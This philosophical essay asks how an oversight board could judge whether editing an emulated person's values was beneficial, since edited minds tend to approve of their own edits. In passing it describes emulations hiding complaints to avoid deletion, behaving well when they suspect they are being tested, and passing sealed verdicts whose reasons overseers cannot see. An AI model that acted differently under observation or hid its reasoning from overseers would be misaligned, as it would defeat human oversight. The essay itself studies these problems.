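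The board would then meet a grateful Ada almost as often after a bad edit as after a good one. Her gratitude should raise the board's confidence that the edit was good only from 50% to 51%, and not at all if the laboratory had made a hundred copies. But if the board had learned that three of the ten copies interviewed were glad and seven objected, it could have been nearly certain that the edit was bad, because a good edit would almost never produce seven objectors.

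If the versions differ in quality, discarding those that object removes some of the bad ones. But all the remaining versions are glad, so the board cannot use their gladness to tell which edits were good.

Emulations' reports about an edit can mislead even if none of them lies. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a city whose residents watch rolls of a die and choose which ones to report. The city's Green faction is suspicious of anyone who reports more than one blue roll for every three green ones, so a visitor who listens to the residents will hear mostly about green rolls, whatever the actual results. Emulations who expect the laboratory to delete complainers have a similar reason to keep their complaints to themselves.

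Emulations could come to approve of their edits even if no one aimed for that approval. Shulman describes how an owner could test methods of training or altering emulations on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the others to free up hardware. A copy who resents what the owner did to her probably works less well, so an owner who selects only for output will also select for contentment.

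The selection may start before the first edit. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) predicts that investors will want to copy the few capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values, because those people are the most likely to repay their loans. He adds that someone could change values faster by combining crude modifications with repeated experiments from identical starting points, though he does not recommend it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to think it good to be an emulation. They may be right, but in such an economy we would expect them to think so even if most people would hate the life, because people who would hate it would seldom be copied.

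### Briefing an unedited copy

Bostrom and Shulman's list of safeguards includes having earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of a later modification and then approve or veto it. The laboratory could start Ada's saved state and let the edited Ada spend a week describing her life to this unedited copy. The copy could also read the new research, listen to recordings of the monthly calls and talk to her husband. She would then judge the new life by the old standard, a verdict that Paul and Healy's surveys lack.

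An unedited copy would approve fewer edits than an edited one, but her approval might be more useful as evidence. Suppose she would endorse 70% of good edits and 20% of bad ones. If an edit was equally likely to be good or bad, her approval would raise the probability that it was good from 50% to 78%. Approval from an edited copy who welcomes nearly everything would raise it only to 54%.

The unedited Ada would still be judging from a description. This matters little for long hours of concentration, which she can imagine, but much more for an ability no human has had. Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. The unedited Ada might then feel some of what the edited Ada feels during a nine-hour day of concentration. But the edit has altered some of those areas, so the two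 may no longer match in the areas she most needs to read.

The laboratory could also cheat by rehearsing the briefing on five hundred unedited copies of Ada and giving the official copy whichever version had persuaded the most of them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let someone find a mind's psychological weaknesses by experiment and then exploit them in every copy. The board should therefore insist that the laboratory give a single recorded briefing and disclose any rehearsals. It could also send someone to argue the other side.

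The edited Ada may know things that she doesn't want the laboratory to hear, perhaps about her marriage. Hanson describes a "safe" that would keep them private. Two emulations each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computation, where the copies talk freely. The copies can never leave, and the only output is a single yes or no. One emulation can thereby show the other that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know". But the board would get a verdict without reasons and could not check whether the edited Ada had misled her unedited copy.

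### Undoing the edit and keeping the memories

An unedited copy has only heard about the edited life, but the laboratory might be able to make a copy who remembers it. To do so, the laboratory would duplicate the edited Ada and restore the duplicate's old attachment to her family, leaving her memories of the past months intact. The duplicate would be like a patient whose doctor has switched off the stimulator, except that no illness would return.

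Suppose she loves her family as she used to, remembers the long days, and asks to have the edit back. That would be strong evidence in the edit's favour, because weakened attachment could no longer explain her approval. She would also be approving despite a good reason to object, since she would now miss the people she had neglected.

A refusal would be harder to interpret. She might refuse because the edited life really was poorer, or because she felt so guilty about the monthly calls that she couldn't judge the rest of that life fairly. Her memories would also be biased. If she remembered a conversation with her daughter as dull, she would have to work out whether it had been dull or she had been unable to enjoy it.

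It is also doubtful that anyone could do this. *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to Shulman, points out that when copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that keeps everything they learned. The laboratory would face a similar problem if it tried to combine the attachments of one Ada with the memories of another. If it combined them wrongly, it would create a third Ada, whose judgment might be unreliable on any subject.

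### Splitting the edit

An editor could avoid much of this trouble by not changing whatever a person uses to judge her life. If the laboratory had improved Ada's concentration without changing her attachments, the board could treat her opinion of the edit much like her opinion of a new pair of glasses.

Hanson's reply to Shulman also casts doubt on this, because it is not obvious that values can be easily separated from the rest of a large mind. Shulman thinks owners could learn where an emulation's loyalties lie by watching its software directly, and a board might use the same method to check that an edit had not changed them. But the board would have to know which activity in the simulated brain amounts to caring about a daughter. Hanson also expects the complexity of brains to limit the tweaks editors can make. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely,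 and more likely to have weaker inclinations, for instance towards art, sex or parenting. If he is right, feasible edits will often change the inclinations by which a person judges her life.

Ada's edit was of this kind. The laboratory could still divide it into two parts and compare four copies.

| | Attachment unchanged | Attachment weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration unchanged | The unedited Ada | A copy who has lost closeness and gained nothing |
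| Concentration improved | A copy who can work for nine hours and still misses home | The edited Ada |

The copy who can work nine hours and still misses home may be the best witness. She knows from experience what the long days are like, and she still has the feelings that the full edit would weaken. The board could ask her whether she would give up those feelings to make the days easier. Ada had refused only edits that weakened her attachment, so she might well agree to have this copy made.

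If the copy who has only lost closeness were also glad, the board would know that weakened attachment can produce gladness by itself, and it would no longer need any benefit to explain why the edited Ada is glad. But to make this copy, the laboratory would have to do to her what Ada had refused and give her nothing in return, which no decent board would allow. The two parts of the edit may also be inseparable, if Ada can concentrate for nine hours only because she has stopped thinking about home.

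### Editing in small steps

The laboratory could weaken Ada's attachment gradually and ask her after each step whether to continue. Unlike a single large edit, this would let her object while she still had most of her old outlook.

The danger is that small losses add up. Suppose she accepts any step that removes no more than 5% of the attachment she has at the time. After fourteen steps of 5%, she has less than half of it left (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and she has agreed to every one. Shulman fears something similar for whole populations. Emulations under heavy competition might keep adopting changes that make them more productive at some risk to their sanity or values, and could in time become a population that earlier generations, human or emulated, would have thought worthless.

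It could help if the laboratory started a fresh copy of the original Ada at every step and asked her about the total change so far, instead of asking the latest Ada about the latest 5%. Shulman proposes similar resets for enforcing a treaty between two states that distrust each other. Inspection teams made up of copies of emulations from both sides would regularly return to saved states, partly so that they could not carry home the secrets they had seen. Shulman also thinks these resets would stop the copies' loyalties from drifting.

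The original Ada would probably stop the process long before the fourteenth step. But Shulman is writing about emulations who willingly accept deletion for the sake of a larger group, and Ada may feel differently about being started up to answer questions for an afternoon. Copies of one person also share her blind spots. Shulman's teams combine different lineages because neither side trusts the other's copies, and a board might want an emulation of someone else on the panel for a similar reason.

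### Fixing the criteria beforehand

Before the edit, Ada could write down what would count as success or failure. She might require that she still ring home without a reminder and still be able to tell from her daughter's voice when something is wrong. The board would promise to apply her criteria and publish the result. If the edited Ada did not meet them, the edit would count as a failure even if she said the calls had never mattered much.

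Physicists do something similar when they think their hopes might influence a measurement. According to *Blind Analyses*, they keep the final answer hidden from themselves until the last step and commit in advance to publishing it, so they cannot adjust the analysis until it gives the answer they like. The board could also blind its assessors by having them listen to recorded calls without knowing which Ada was speaking. Ada's list could still be wrong, just as a blind analysis can. A ten-year-old listing the requirements for a good adult life would probably leave out most of what adults enjoy. Ada knew far more about her own life than a child knows about adulthood, but she could still have left out a benefit she had never experienced.

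The edited Ada could also satisfy the list without caring about what lay behind it. She could ring twice a week because the list required it, and be bored each time. Shulman suggests testing copies' loyalties in staged situations, so the laboratory might fake a call in which a daughter tries to hide that she has been crying. But Hanson expects emulations to know that people sometimes put them in simulations they can't tell from reality. They would suspect a test whenever something unusual happened and be on their best behaviour. Ada would have less reason for suspicion if the laboratory staged only ordinary calls, but the laboratory would still be deceiving her about her family.

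### Trying the opposite edit

The laboratory could also make a copy with the reverse edit, which strengthens her attachment and shortens her concentration, and ask whether she is glad of the change. Suppose she is delighted. She works two hours a day, talks to her family all evening, and can't imagine why anyone would want to live differently. The edited Ada feels the same about her nine-hour days.

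Both could be right only if a change in either direction would have made the original Ada better off. That is possible, but it would be an odd coincidence. More probably, edits of this kind make people approve of them, so the board should give little weight to either copy's approval.

If the copy with the reverse edit objected, the board should be careful about concluding that approval tracks the quality of an edit. The two copies might answer differently even if neither edit was better, because a stronger attachment gives one more to complain about whenever she has to work, while a weaker attachment gives the edited Ada less to complain about at any time. Many edits, such as one that lets an emulation follow ten conversations at once, also have no obvious opposite.

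### Whether the unedited judge is biased too

Several of these tests rely on an unedited Ada, who may prefer her life simply because it is the one she has. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call an irrational preference for the present state of affairs "status quo bias", and suspect that it lies behind much of the opposition to human enhancement. Their evidence includes a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

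An unedited Ada who prefers her old life and an edited Ada who prefers her new one could both be like these customers. This is a reason to expect some approval of bad edits, even when the edits do nothing to promote approval.

Bostrom and Ord suggest asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as intelligence, whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is better than either more or less. A quantity that can vary widely usually has few such amounts, so without an explanation we should suspect status quo bias.

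Bostrom and Ord accept some reasons for thinking that a trait is already at its best value. They agree that nobody would gain if everyone grew four inches taller, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people as they are. Evolution may also have found the best ratio of heart size to body size, but they doubt that it did the same for intelligence, since our ancestors had no use for long periods of abstract thought. They concede that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one.

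Hardly anyone would want Ada to concentrate less than she does, so by Bostrom and Ord's rule, a critic who objects to any improvement in her concentration should explain why its present level is right. The same rule applies to Ada's own view of her attachment. She refused to have it weakened, and she might also refuse to have it greatly strengthened, because she would get no work done. If asked why the present amount is right, she could reply that she has built her marriage and her career around it, and that changing it would disrupt both.

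Anyone who finds this too convenient can use Bostrom and Ord's second check, the "Double Reversal Test". In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, so people take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to offset it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. It would be absurd to add more of the chemical to prevent this. If the extra intelligence is welcome then, it is hard to see why people should have refused the therapy had the chemical never been there.

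A similar case about Ada's concentration gives the same result. Suppose a hardware fault takes away two of her good hours a day, an edit restores them, and engineers then repair the fault, leaving her with two more good hours than she had at first. She would be very unlikely to ask them to bring the fault back. If she had refused an edit that only lengthened her concentration, the board would have had some reason to suspect status quo bias, and to discount the same refusal from an unedited copy.

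Suppose that a fault makes her miss her family so badly that she can't work. With her agreement, the laboratory weakens her attachment to them to its usual strength. Then the engineers discover that the fault will soon clear up on its own, which will leave her cooler towards her husband and daughters than she has ever been. She still loves them as much as she always did, and everything we know about her suggests that she would ask the laboratory to undo the weakening before that happens. Her refusal of the real edit therefore doesn't look like a mere preference for things as they are.

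Bostrom and Ord consider only whether a change would have good consequences, and leave open whether other moral limits apply. So even if a board had found that Ada was biased, this would have given it a reason to argue with her before the edit, but not permission to make the edit without her agreement.
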